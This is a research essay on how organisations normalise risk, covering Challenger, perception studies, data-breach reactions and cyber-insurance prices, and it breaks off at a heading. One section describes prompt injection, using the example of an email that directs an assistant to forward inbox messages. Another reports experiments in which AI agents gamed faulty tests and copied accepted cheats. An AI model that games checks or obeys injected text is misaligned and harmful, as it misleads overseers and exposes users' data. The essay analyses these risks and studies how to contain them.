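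People feel the first two boundaries every day, but often can't see the third until they cross it. When several safeguards protect against the same accident, dropping one usually has no visible effect. In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, Rasmussen argued that competition forces managers to keep adapting, so organisations need visible indicators of where safe operation ends.

People in an office that uses an AI agent might face the same pressures. Suppose an employee has to approve 200 of the agent's actions a day, and each takes 15 seconds to check properly, for a total of 50 minutes. If the employee starts approving actions without reading them, the work immediately takes less time, and on most days nothing goes wrong. The manager sees only that the work is getting done faster.

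NASA was under both kinds of pressure. It had won support for the shuttle by promising Congress that the programme would largely pay for itself, which tied its funding to a busy launch schedule. Vaughan describes managers and engineers working evenings and weekends to finish the paperwork. After NASA declared the shuttle "operational" following its fourth flight, engineers could no longer interrupt the schedule to find out why the seals behaved as they did, so long as they had figures suggesting that it was safe to fly.

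Rasmussen's model organises what investigators have found after accidents, and he did not measure how fast or how often organisations drift. The model is also hard to refute, because an organisation that has not had an accident may not have reached the boundary yet. Rasmussen himself warned against using broken rules as a test. Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, a summary of his paper, says that people in practice never follow rules to the letter. An investigator can therefore find violations after nearly any accident, and would find them in safe organisations too.

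### How perception shifts

In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues tested whether people's judgement changes when they see more or less of something. They showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For one group, about half the dots came from the blue end throughout, while for the other that share fell to 6%. As blue dots became rare, people in the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Neither warning people about the effect nor paying them to be consistent prevented it.

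The researchers found the same widening with faces that looked threatening and with research proposals that seemed unethical. As bad cases became rarer, people judged milder ones more harshly, which is the opposite of what happened at NASA. The researchers tested the reverse with the dots, but not with the faces or the proposals. When blue dots became more common, people grew less willing to call a borderline dot blue. The idea that frequent breaches narrow people's notion of a serious breach is therefore a reasonable extension of a result about colours, but it has not been established.

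It also can't explain much of what happened at NASA, where engineers measured the damage in thousandths of an inch. Their acceptable limit changed, but their perception of the damage didn't have to, since they could see that 0.171 inches was more than 0.053.

A study of the weather suggests how quickly people stop remarking on something unusual. For *Rapidly Declining Remarkability of Temperature Anomalies May Obscure Public Perception of Climate Change*, Frances Moore, Nick Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analysed more than two billion Twitter posts from across the United States. People posted more about the weather when temperatures were unusual for the place and season, but less so if the same temperatures had occurred in recent years. The researchers estimated that people judged what weather was normal by what they had experienced two to eight years earlier.

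The same posts suggest that people commented less on extreme temperatures without having adapted to them, because those temperatures still made the mood of their posts more negative. A company should therefore be careful about reading a fall in complaints as a sign that customers no longer mind a fault. The comparison has limits, since nobody chooses whether to approve a heatwave, and posting about something is different from objecting to it.

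In *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009), Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman had participants act as auditors and decide whether to approve other people's estimates of the money in jars of pennies. The estimators had a financial reason to exaggerate. Auditors were more likely to approve inflated estimates that had risen gradually over many rounds than similar ones that appeared after a sudden jump.

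Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025, after an internal investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in work behind four other papers. She denies committing misconduct. The 2009 paper was not one of the four, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on it without replication by other researchers.

The Challenger record only partly fits the idea of gradual change. The deepest damage found in a joint between booster sections came on the second flight, so the damage there did not deepen gradually, though it did become more frequent and spread to the backup rings. The sudden jump to 0.171 inches in a nozzle joint alarmed people, as Gino and Bazerman would predict, but NASA then accepted it through a procedure designed for that kind of alarm.

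### AI agents and prompt injection

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a 2025 essay. His main case was prompt injection, an attack in which an AI agent reads outside text, such as a web page or an email, and treats part of it as an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison, who had been worrying about the same thing, quotes Rehberger's argument that companies "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security" (*The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, 2025). Because the agent behaves well most of the time, companies relax their precautions or stop having people check its work.

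AI developers describe the weakness openly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* attributes it to the lack of a clear separation between instructions the system should trust and data it should only process. In the Forum's example, hidden text in a stranger's email directs an assistant to collect and forward sensitive messages from the user's inbox. The Forum says research on defences is still maturing, and that companies should not rely on detecting attacks.

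It recommends limiting the damage instead. An agent is most dangerous when it can read private data, receive text from strangers, and send information out. One proposal is never to allow all three at once. But an ordinary email assistant needs all three to answer a message from a new customer, and the Forum acknowledges that restricting agents can make them less useful.

Companies have deployed AI agents anyway. The Forum lists agents that browse the web, write software and connect to outside services as products already in use. In November 2026, the Harvard researcher Sumer Vaid described agents as ubiquitous in modern work.

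By late 2026 developers had ways to contain prompt injection, but no general cure. One design, called CaMeL, turns the user's request into restricted code and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that a stranger's text can't silently redirect the agent. That protects only systems built in this way, and the Forum thinks fixed controls may not give the right balance of security and usefulness by themselves. In August 2026, Willison (2026) passed on advice to run unattended coding agents in an isolated environment, restrict their network access, monitor them, and keep passwords and keys out of their reach. That is sensible advice for people who expect some attacks to succeed. (Criminals who use agents to break into other people's systems, as many did in the autumn of 2026, are a separate problem.)

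### Drift or a risk knowingly taken?

Rehberger's comparison with NASA is weakest in how the two cases began. NASA started with a design that allowed no damage and then moved away from it, while developers released agents that were already open to prompt injection and disclosed this. A company that reads the Forum's warnings and still connects an agent to its email has accepted a known risk in return for a benefit. Feynman's comparison to Russian roulette arguably fits that company better than NASA, although most of the company's losses would be far smaller.

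Accepting a known risk can be reasonable. Suppose, with invented figures, that an online shop uses an agent to draft refunds, which an employee approves. The agent saves $50,000 a year. The shop estimates a 2% annual chance of a successful attack costing $500,000, which is an expected loss of $10,000 a year, so the agent is worth having.

After a year without incident, the shop lets the agent pay refunds without approval and read every customer's account. The agent now saves $70,000 a year, but a successful attack could cost $5 million. Even if the chance of one is still 2% a year, the expected loss is $100,000, which is more than the savings. The shop will reverse the change if it repeats its calculation, but not if it reasons, as NASA did, that the risk is acceptable because nothing has gone wrong so far. The original decision to use an agent was a deliberate trade, and the drift began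 later, when the shop expanded the agent's powers because of its good record.

Rehberger's claim that companies become less cautious over time is about this later stage. It is plausible, but establishing it would require records showing that companies loosened permissions and dropped approvals after using agents without incident, even though they had no new evidence that the agents were safer. The Forum offers only a hint of this when it warns that some users may ignore approval requests or click through them, creating an illusion of oversight.

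In one respect, a good record is even weaker evidence of safety for an AI agent than it was for the shuttle, because attackers, unlike the hot gas that damaged the shuttle's seals, choose their targets. A year without an attack may only mean that nobody has yet thought the agent worth attacking, and that can change as soon as the company gives it access to something valuable.

### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

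AI agents can also pick up a fault from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a test whose expected answer was wrong, so correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

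When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected by an automatic check. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. To isolate the effect of seeing accepted cheats, Vaid also planted different numbers of them in the record.

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
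|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single precedent accounted for most of the effect, as Vaughan argued it did at NASA. Luna's high starting figure probably reflects a sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In another experiment, that sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. But Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

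Agents seem to have treated acceptance partly as permission. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. It did not fall further, perhaps because the record also showed agents how to pass. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Warnings were much less effective once a cheat had been accepted. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% cheated if nobody had labelled the earlier cheat, but 82% did if the record showed it as accepted.

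Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Apart from placing the planted cheaters, Vaid did not control which agents had cheating neighbours, so these figures are weaker evidence of influence than those in the table. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%), but the difference nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes.

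No people took part in these experiments. Vaid expected agents to copy one another because language models learn from human writing, and because earlier research had found that people break rules more readily after seeing others do so. The results fit that reasoning but can't confirm it for people, since a model may copy working code because it is good at continuing a pattern. They show that, in some models, a fault can spread through a group after being accepted once, without cost pressure, tiredness or a long run of safe outcomes. The engineers at NASA faced all three, along with years of test results to argue over and careers that depended on the answer.

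## Do customers and investors react less as breaches multiply?

Most customers stay with a company after a data breach, but there is little evidence that they react less than they used to, or that they now find breaches acceptable. The average fall in the company's share price is usually less than 1%, and researchers disagree about whether investors' reactions have shrunk. The weaker these reactions are, the less reason a company has to be more secure than its competitors.

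Breach fatigue is the usual name for people responding less to data breaches as they encounter more of them. The term covers three different claims, and people often use evidence for one to support another.

| Claim | What would support it | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| People feel less | Less anxiety or anger after a breach than after a similar one years earlier | People stop talking about a breach because the story is over |
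| People do less | Fewer people change passwords, accept credit monitoring or leave the company | There is nothing useful left to do |
| People accept more | People call a level of security good enough that they would once have condemned | People still object but see no way to change anything |

All three are claims about change over time, so a one-time survey of how people reacted can't establish any of them. Much of the research consists of such surveys.

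### What people feel

Bachura, Valecha and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Public Response to Data Breaches*, tracked the public's emotions for two months after a single breach. In June 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems. The hackers took personnel files and the background investigations of 21.5 million people. The researchers bought 18,764 tweets with the hashtag #OPMHack and used software to count words expressing anxiety, anger and sadness. Anxiety was high at first, a long period of anger followed, and sadness rose shortly before the discussion died down.

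The evidence for fatigue is that tweeting fell off faster after the later news events. On the day after each of the first four major news events, the number of tweets fell by an average of 35%. After the last two events, on 9 and 10 July, it fell by 84%. In Iowa State University's *Combating data breach fatigue*, Rui Chen, one of the researchers, interprets the quick fall as either acceptance or apathy.

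There are more ordinary explanations. The last event was the resignation of the agency's director, which gave the story a natural ending. It also fell on a Friday, and people tweeted less at weekends, although the second event fell on a Friday too. A study of one breach also can't show whether earlier breaches had dulled people's response to it. The researchers could identify only 140 of the 8,379 users as victims. These users expressed more sadness than everyone else, but there was no clear difference in anger or anxiety. The researchers said they could not yet test fatigue directly because they didn't know which victims had turned down offers of protection.

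Interviews by the standards agency NIST provide better evidence of weariness, but mostly with security chores. The Internet Society's *'Security Fatigue' Complicates the Battle Against Data Breaches* (2016) reports signs of fatigue in 25 of 40 interviews with ordinary computer users around Washington, D.C., and in central Pennsylvania. The researchers were not looking for fatigue and noticed it only when they analysed the transcripts. One person said of the constant warnings of viruses and suspicious emails, "I think I am desensitized to it".

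NIST's *'Security Fatigue' Can Cause Computer Users to Feel Hopeless and Act Recklessly* attributes security fatigue to the number of decisions people have to make, such as choosing and remembering 25 or 30 passwords. Many of those interviewed didn't know anyone who had been hacked, so repeated breaches can hardly explain their weariness. The interviews also took place in 2011, before the very large thefts of card data from the American retailers Target and Home Depot. They show that people tire of protecting themselves, which could make a breach more likely, but not that people mind breaches less.

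Customers' anger is also an unreliable guide to whether they will leave. SoS-VO's *Fear Trumps Anger When It Comes to Data Breaches* describes a survey of 208 American consumers in which angry customers complained, while frightened ones tended not to come back. A company that sees fewer angry posts after a breach may still be losing customers.

### What people say they do

*Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (Ablon, Heaton and colleagues, 2016) reports a 2015 RAND survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,038 American adults. About 26% remembered receiving notice of a breach in the previous year, and about half of those had received more than one. Among people who had ever received a notice, 11% said they had stopped dealing with the company, and 62% had accepted free credit monitoring, which alerts people to signs that someone is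 borrowing in their name.

RAND's *One-Fourth of American Adults Notified of Data Breach in Past Year* (2016) presents the 62% acceptance rate as evidence against breach fatigue. That rate is hard to reconcile with general apathy, but it doesn't rule out a decline, since the rate might have been higher when breach notices were rare. The figure also relies on people's memories, and Bachura and colleagues cite industry research suggesting that fewer than half of those affected accept such offers.

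The year before, the Ponemon Institute had surveyed 1,000 consumers for the security company RSA, with gloomier results. Dark Reading (2014) reported that only 14% said a breach at a company they used would affect their shopping or banking. Yet about half said they had started using credit cards more and debit cards less. A marketing manager at RSA suggested that people would rather dispute a charge than lose money from their bank account. Switching cards is a sensible precaution, but researchers would miss it if they counted only the customers who leave a retailer.

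*Breach Fatigue* (2016), a study from Ohio State University, comes closer to testing whether experience changes behaviour. It used a 77-question survey to compare people affected directly by a breach, people affected indirectly, and people not affected at all. Their security habits were statistically similar, which suggests that personal experience of a breach doesn't make people much more careful. But this comparison doesn't test for fatigue, which would mean that people who have been through several breaches do less than people who have been through one. The groups might also be similar because unaffected people took precautions after reading about other people's breaches.

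Any trend in these surveys could also come from changes in what thieves steal. In *Are data breaches the new norm?*, Markos, Peña and colleagues (2023) analysed survey responses from 890 affected consumers and found that their attitudes and actions varied with the type of data. As an invented example, suppose 60% of people act when thieves take their financial details and 20% act when thieves take only their email address. If half of victims lose financial details and the rest lose only an email address, 40% of all victims act. If the share losing financial details falls to a quarter, only 30% act, even though nobody has become less sensitive to either kind of theft.

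### What customers actually do

Sales records avoid the problem of faulty memory. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, studied debit-card purchases at Home Depot, the largest American home-improvement retailer. In September 2014 the company admitted that criminals had used malicious software on its tills to steal 56 million card numbers. The data covered purchases that one large bank had processed at 302 Home Depot stores over 20 weeks, about half of them before the news broke.

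Sales of home-improvement goods vary with the season, so a simple comparison of sales before and after the news could mislead. The breach also affected the whole chain, which left no untouched stores for comparison. The researchers instead used the location of the main rival, Lowe's. They reasoned that angry customers could easily switch if a Lowe's was within three miles, as it was for 188 of the stores, but would mostly have to stay with Home Depot at the other 114. They then calculated

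effect = change in sales near a Lowe's − change in sales elsewhere

In a difference-in-differences analysis, the estimated effect of Home Depot's breach was close to zero, both for sales and for the number of visits. If customers had responded by switching to other stores, the estimate would have been negative.

The margin of error for visits runs from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 7%, and the margin for sales is wider, from about −16% to +19%. These figures rule out a mass move to Lowe's, but a few customers in every hundred could have left without the method detecting it. It would also miss people who cut their spending equally at both groups of stores.

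Customers of other companies have reacted, though not for long. Hydari and colleagues describe earlier research on a retailer that suffered a breach in only one of its sales channels, such as its shops or website. Customers of that channel spent less, and some moved to the retailer's unaffected channel. Regular customers reacted less strongly, and the effect faded with time. Molitor's *Customer Responses and Economic Consequences of Data Breach Announcements* examined a breach of more than 380 million customer records at a hospitality company and found that its revenue fell for about two months before recovering.

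Each of these studies follows customers of one company after one breach. They provide good evidence that most customers stay or soon return, but they can't show that customers would have been less forgiving ten years earlier.

### Reasons to do nothing

Doing nothing after a breach may be reasonable. In the RAND survey, 32% of people who had received a notice said the breach had cost them nothing, even counting inconvenience. Pang and Vance note in *Breached and Denied* that the financial cost of breaches to individuals is still hard to identify. Leaving the company doesn't recover the stolen data, and it reduces future risk only if the next company is safer. Customers generally can't tell whether it is, for the same reason that buyers in a market for lemons can't tell a good car from a bad one. RAND points out that people can easily switch shops, but not health insurers, mortgage companies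 or employers.

Some people don't react to a breach because they haven't heard about it. Dark Reading also described a survey of 4,000 consumers by the research firm Software Advice, in which 77% were unaware of a very large breach at eBay that year. The firm concluded that the public might have reached "peak breach" and was responding to the news with indifference. But low awareness doesn't show that people heard the news and didn't care. It may only mean that the breach got less coverage or affected fewer of the people surveyed.

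Others may care a great deal but feel powerless to control what companies know about them. Nora Draper and Joseph Turow, who study media and communication, called this "digital resignation" in 2019 and argued that companies encourage it. Resigned customers may behave just like contented ones, since neither group leaves. Some of the people NIST interviewed sound resigned. They asked how they could possibly protect their data when large organisations so often fail to.

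One way to tell resignation from acceptance is to see whether people leave when they have an easy alternative. Home Depot's customers near a Lowe's could easily have switched, but hardly any seem to have done so. That counts against the idea that people stay only because they are trapped, at least for stolen card numbers, where a bank will often cancel the fraudulent charge. But those customers may still have been resigned if they assumed that Lowe's was no safer.

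Very little of this research directly examines whether people accept weaker security than they once did. In RAND's survey, 77% of those who had received a breach notice were highly satisfied with the company's response. This doesn't show that they accepted weak security, because they were rating only the response. When RAND asked what a company should do after a breach, 68% said they would be highly satisfied if it made sure that nothing similar could happen again, and they valued this more than compensation. Although few were willing to leave a company over a breach, most still wanted it to prevent another.

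### Is breach fatigue a myth?

Security Magazine's *Dispelling the Dangerous Myth of Data Breach Fatigue* argues that the idea that customers react less as breaches multiply is largely a myth. It cites a survey by the credit-reporting company Experian in which 72% of people who had received notice of a breach updated their anti-virus software, and one in five stopped doing business with the company. The article warns that companies that believe in fatigue may do only the legal minimum for their customers. It adds that lawyers are still ready to sue on consumers' behalf, even if some consumers are tired of breaches.

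Experian, which sponsored the survey, has an interest in companies taking customers' reactions seriously, since the article ends by directing readers to Experian's material on preparing for breaches. RSA, which paid for the gloomier Ponemon survey, sells security products too. The two surveys also conflict less than they seem to, since most customers stay even if one in five leaves.

Home Depot's sales records show no fall in visits anywhere near Experian's one in five. Not every Home Depot shopper had received a notice, and some of those who left may have gone somewhere other than a nearby Lowe's. People probably also overstate how firmly they broke with a company, or forget that they went back. Breach fatigue is still unproven rather than a myth, so the warning to companies against relying on customers' apathy is a good one.

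### How an event study works

Researchers measure investors' reactions with an event study, which estimates how much of a change in a share price came from a particular piece of news. The quantity they want is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − return predicted from the market

The prediction uses the share's beta, which measures how strongly its price usually moves with the market. Suppose a company announces a breach and its shares fall 3% on a day when the whole market falls 1%. If its beta is 1.2, its shares would have been expected to fall 1.2% anyway, so the abnormal return is

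−3% − (1.2 × −1%) = −1.8%

For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $180 million. Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns for a few days around the announcement, in case the news leaks early or investors take time to absorb it. Some also adjust for differences in returns between large and small companies, and between shares that are cheap and expensive relative to book value.

How much a breach appears to hurt a company's share price can depend on which days a study measures. *The Shareholder Perspective on Security Breaches* (Allen Michel, Jacob Oded and Israel Shaked, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) describes a study of 344 breaches at public companies between 2005 and 2017. Shares typically fell before the announcement and rose over the next 20 days, often by more than they had lost. The pattern appeared mainly when companies controlled the timing of the news, and the researchers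 suspect that information leaked beforehand. If they are right, a study that starts measuring on the day of the announcement could miss most of the fall.

Their results also include weak evidence against fatigue. Shares in large chain stores recovered about twice as much as shares in banks, which had suffered breaches more often. The researchers suggest that investors may have found the banks' promises to improve less credible, which would mean that repeated breaches made investors harder to reassure.

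### Have investors' reactions shrunk?

In the best-known test, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2011) compared share-price reactions to security breaches before and after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 and found a significantly smaller effect afterwards. The largest losses came from breaches that made a company's systems unavailable. Gordon and colleagues thought investors had lowered their estimates of the cost of a breach after reading about many that did not devastate the companies involved. They suggested that the cost might have fallen because companies had become better at recovering and customers seemed less inclined to leave.

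But the reaction may never have been very large. Kannan, Rees and Sridhar (2007), in *Market Reactions to Information Security Breach Announcements*, found no significantly negative abnormal returns, even when they separated breaches by type, company and period. Acquisti, Friedman and Telang did find a significant fall in share prices on the day of the announcement, which grew the next day and then faded. Quick recoveries are therefore not new, and they don't show that investors have grown tired of breaches.

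Later studies have continued to find small average losses. Tanimura and Wehrly's *The Market Value and Reputational Effects from Lost Confidential Information* covers incidents from 2000 to 2007. Richardson, Smith and Watson's *Much Ado about Nothing* used a much larger set of disclosures and found that, apart from a few catastrophic breaches, the consequences for companies were very small. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, by Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021), found substantial losses when attackers took personal financial information. Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024) collected incidents from news headlines for *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* and tested directly whether the reaction had changed.

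| Study | Sample | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Tanimura and Wehrly | 152 incidents, 2000–2007 | −0.23% |
| Richardson and colleagues | 827 disclosures by 417 companies | A loss of less than 0.3% |
| Kamiya and colleagues | Successful cyberattacks on listed companies | −0.77% |
| Celeny and colleagues | 167 incidents at 73 companies, 2012–2022 | −0.74% to −0.89%, depending on the method |

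These averages don't fall as the samples get newer, but they don't show a reliable trend in either direction because the studies selected incidents differently. Celeny and colleagues left out companies worth less than $300 million and included only incidents that made the financial news, which were probably more serious. Richardson and colleagues used a public register of breaches, many of them minor.

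Within their own sample, Celeny and colleagues found no steady rise or fall in losses over time. The largest losses in the full sample came in 2021 and 2022, the opposite of what fatigue would predict, though few of the yearly figures differed reliably from zero. Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a later version of the work, *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*.

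Celeny and colleagues also questioned earlier researchers' claims that the average loss was statistically significant. The usual test treats each incident as separate evidence. But many of the companies are similar, often technology firms, so their shares tend to move together, and share prices also swing more than usual around an incident. In one version of the analysis, with 126 incidents, the average loss was 0.84% and the test statistic was −2.58. By convention, a statistic below about −1.96 is considered unlikely to be due to chance. Allowing for shares that move together moved the statistic to −2.10, and allowing for the bigger swings as well moved it to −1.23, which means chance could explain the estimated loss, though it was still 0.84%.

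Averages also hide large differences between incidents, and investors may ignore most breaches but still react strongly to a serious one. For data breaches, excluding incidents such as ransomware, Celeny and colleagues estimated an average loss of 1.3%, or $1.9 billion. The median was only $105 million, so a few very large companies account for much of the average. The estimated loss for healthcare companies was 5.2%, but that estimate is based on few incidents and has a wide margin of error.

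Research on breaches at S&P 500 companies between 2013 and 2021 found significantly weaker reactions than studies from the previous decade had reported. But those studies used different samples, and Celeny and colleagues, who used a single method throughout a similar period, found no decline in reactions.

Longer-term comparisons give different results. Comparitech, a consumer technology site, compared companies' share prices with the NASDAQ index over the six months after a breach. The shares lagged the index by 13.4% for breaches before 2015, beat it by 4.9% for breaches from 2015 to 2019, and lagged it by 6.6% for breaches since 2020. The site suggests that investors had breach fatigue in the middle period, and that ransomware then renewed their concern. *Cyber Incidents* (2026), a post on a corporate-law site, reports research by ISS STOXX and ISS-Corporate on American companies that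 disclosed significant incidents between 2022 and 2024. Their shares underperformed the market by nearly 5% on average, and the gap grew over time.

Unrelated news can move a share price over six months, so these figures are less reliable than the three-day studies as estimates of what a breach costs. Still, they make it hard to argue that investors have grown steadily more indifferent. If the ISS figures are even roughly right, the most recent serious incidents have hurt shareholders more than the short-term studies suggest.

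### Tolerance or better knowledge?

Even if reactions have shrunk, investors may have learned what breaches really cost rather than become more tolerant of them. One test is to compare the fall in market value with the company's direct costs, such as investigating the breach and compensating customers. If shareholders lose more than the direct costs, they presumably expect the breach to damage future business as well. Tanimura and Wehrly found an average loss in market value of $136 million, similar to the direct costs. On those figures, investors in the early 2000s already expected breaches to do no lasting damage to a company's reputation.

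Kamiya and colleagues found the opposite for the theft of personal financial information, where shareholders lost much more than the company's out-of-pocket costs. An earlier version, *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2018), put the average loss after a breach of customers' personal data at 1.1% of market value. In their theoretical model, an attack on a financially sound company should not affect its reputation if everyone already knows how exposed it is, because the attack is then just bad luck. The extra loss therefore suggests that investors and customers learned something unwelcome about how exposed the companies were.

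Investors seem to have learned something about other companies too, since competitors' shares also fell. But they did distinguish between companies, as the loss was smaller where the board had paid more attention to risk beforehand. The attacked companies don't seem to have been indifferent either, since they strengthened their risk management and cut their chief executives' bonuses.

Better responses to breaches could also weaken the reaction, as Gordon and colleagues suggested. The Singapore university NTU (2026) reports that security improvements reassure investors more when the company discloses the breach promptly. If better responses are the reason, a smaller fall in the share price would reflect a smaller loss.

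A smaller reaction can also mean that investors had already allowed for the risk of a breach. Suppose they expect a 5% chance this year of a breach that would cost a company $100 million. The share price already reflects an expected loss of $5 million, so a breach lowers the company's value by the remaining $95 million. If breaches become more common and investors put the chance at 30%, the same breach lowers it by only $70 million, because the price already reflects the other $30 million. *Anatomy of Cyber Risk*, a study of data from 2002 to 2021, supports this explanation, since it links companies' exposure to cyber risk to lower valuations. Event studies don't measure that loss, because it happens before the breach.

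Frequent breaches can weaken customers' reactions in a similar way, without anyone becoming tired or tolerant. Imagine that half the suppliers of an AI assistant are careful, with a 5% chance of a breach each year, and half are careless, with a 20% chance. A customer who hears that a supplier has had a breach can infer that it is probably careless:

20% / (20% + 5%) = 80%

Now suppose attackers improve and the chances rise to 40% for careful suppliers and 55% for careless ones. The same news then implies only a 58% chance (55/95) that the supplier is careless, so the customer has less reason to switch, even though every supplier has become more dangerous.

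That customer is using a relative standard by asking whether the supplier is worse than its competitors. A customer with an absolute standard, who refused any supplier with more than a 10% chance of a breach each year, would originally have accepted the careful suppliers but would now reject them all. As breaches become more common, customers with an absolute standard have more reason to object, while those with a relative standard have less.

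Even if investors judge the cost of breaches accurately, they may also put too little pressure on companies, because shareholders bear only part of that cost. In CSULB's *Data breaches harm companies, but not in the way you might think*, Richardson and colleagues argue that companies' small losses from breaches help explain why so few major companies spend heavily on cyber defence. They quote Jason Spaltro, a head of information security at Sony: "I will not invest $10 million to avoid a possible $1 million loss." His reasoning is sound if the $1 million includes everyone's losses, but a company's accounts usually leave out its customers' time and trouble.

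RAND's survey estimated that 64 million American adults had received a breach notice in the previous year. Among everyone who had ever received one, 68% reported some cost, with a median of $500, so about a third put the cost at $500 or more. If the same was true of the 64 million, their losses came to at least $10.9 billion. These are people's own estimates of their inconvenience, and some may be exaggerated. But investors have no reason to mark down a company's shares for losses it doesn't have to compensate.

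## What do cyber-insurance prices and claims show?

Although claims have risen since 2023, cyber-insurance prices have fallen, mainly because profitable insurers with plenty of capital have competed for customers. Insurers show little sign of having come to tolerate breaches. They raised prices sharply when ransomware cost them money, and US prices stopped falling in 2026 as their profits came under pressure. They also require clients to take some precautions, but have only limited evidence about which ones work.

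An insurer has a more direct interest in breaches than most customers and shareholders do, because it pays for costs such as restoring systems, lost income and legal claims. Insurance prices might therefore be a better guide than share prices to how dangerous breaches are.

### How insurers set a premium

An insurer starts from the average loss it expects. If a company has a 2% chance each year of a breach costing $1 million, then

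expected loss = 0.02 × $1 million = $20,000 a year

The insurer has to charge more than that, because it must also pay staff and brokers, buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers) and make a profit. It therefore aims for a particular loss ratio, the share of premiums it pays out in claims. At a loss ratio of 60%,

premium = $20,000 / 0.60 ≈ $33,300

Suppose competition then forces the insurer to cut the premium by 11%, to about $29,700, while the risk stays the same. The loss ratio rises to about 67%. It would rise about as much if the premium stayed at $33,300 and the chance of a breach rose to 2.25%. A rising loss ratio alone therefore doesn't show whether premiums have fallen or expected losses from breaches have risen.

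An insurer can profit from insuring a careless company if it charges enough, so it has no reason of its own to set an absolute limit on how many breaches are acceptable.

### From a hard market to a soft one

Between 2020 and 2022, insurers raised prices and made cover conditional on specific controls because of losses from ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. These controls included backups that attackers can't reach and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

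The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents US state regulators, collects figures from insurers every year. The table combines figures from NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* with the 2025 figures from *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026). It covers US-based insurers, and the last column is premiums divided by the number of policies.

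| Year | Premiums | Policies | Average premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $2.75 billion | 4.02 million | $690 |
| 2021 | $4.83 billion | 3.75 million | $1,290 |
| 2022 | $7.26 billion | 3.91 million | $1,860 |
| 2023 | $7.25 billion | 4.37 million | $1,660 |
| 2024 | $7.08 billion | 4.37 million | $1,620 |
| 2025 | $7.46 billion | 5.84 million | $1,280 |

From 2020 to 2022, the average premium rose about 2.7-fold while the number of policies fell slightly, so nearly all the growth in total premiums came from higher prices or larger policies. The drop in the average premium in 2025 is less informative because most of that year's new policies were endorsements, which add a small amount of cyber cover to another commercial policy and so pull down the average.

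Brokers and reinsurers track the price of comparable cover, which is a better guide. Dyson (2026), writing for S&P Global, reports that global prices in an index from the broker Marsh had been falling since the third quarter of 2023. *Cyber insurance rates decline despite surge in claims* (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026) reports that clients of another broker, Lockton, paid an average of 11% less in 2025. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance at a Crossroads* (2026) reports that the reinsurer Swiss Re put the worldwide fall at about 13% in 2025 and 5% in 2026. Together, Swiss Re's figures amount to a fall of about 17%, which would raise the loss ratio in the example from 60% to 73% if the risk didn't change.

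Measures of US cyber-insurance prices differ. AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' finances, found that prices fell for eight consecutive quarters through March 2026, most steeply in the last two. Marsh described prices in the first quarter of 2026 as close to flat. Marsh's figures cover its own clients, so the two may be tracking different buyers.

### Why the totals differ

US cyber-insurance premiums for 2025 total about $7.5 billion, or $9.46 billion if the count includes foreign insurers that sell into the United States. AM Best uses the lower figure, and the NAIC gives both.

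The lower total rose by about $380 million in 2025, all of it because the insurer Beazley moved a block of business from an offshore company to a US one. *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Beazley's US premiums rose by $386 million, from $185 million to $571 million. Without the transfer, premiums for US-based insurers would have been roughly flat.

The higher total should be less affected, since a move from a foreign insurer to a domestic one doesn't change the total if it includes both. It rose 3.5% in 2025, after falling 7% the year before.

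Swiss Re estimates the worldwide total for 2026 at $16.4 billion, and the research company GlobalData estimates it at $16.6 billion. *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) gives $16.6 billion for the United States alone, but that is far above the regulators' count and was probably a worldwide figure.

Total premiums can grow while prices fall if customers buy more cover. For example, if premiums rise 5% in a year when prices fall 13%, customers must have bought about 21% more cover (1.05 / 0.87 ≈ 1.21).

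### What happened to claims

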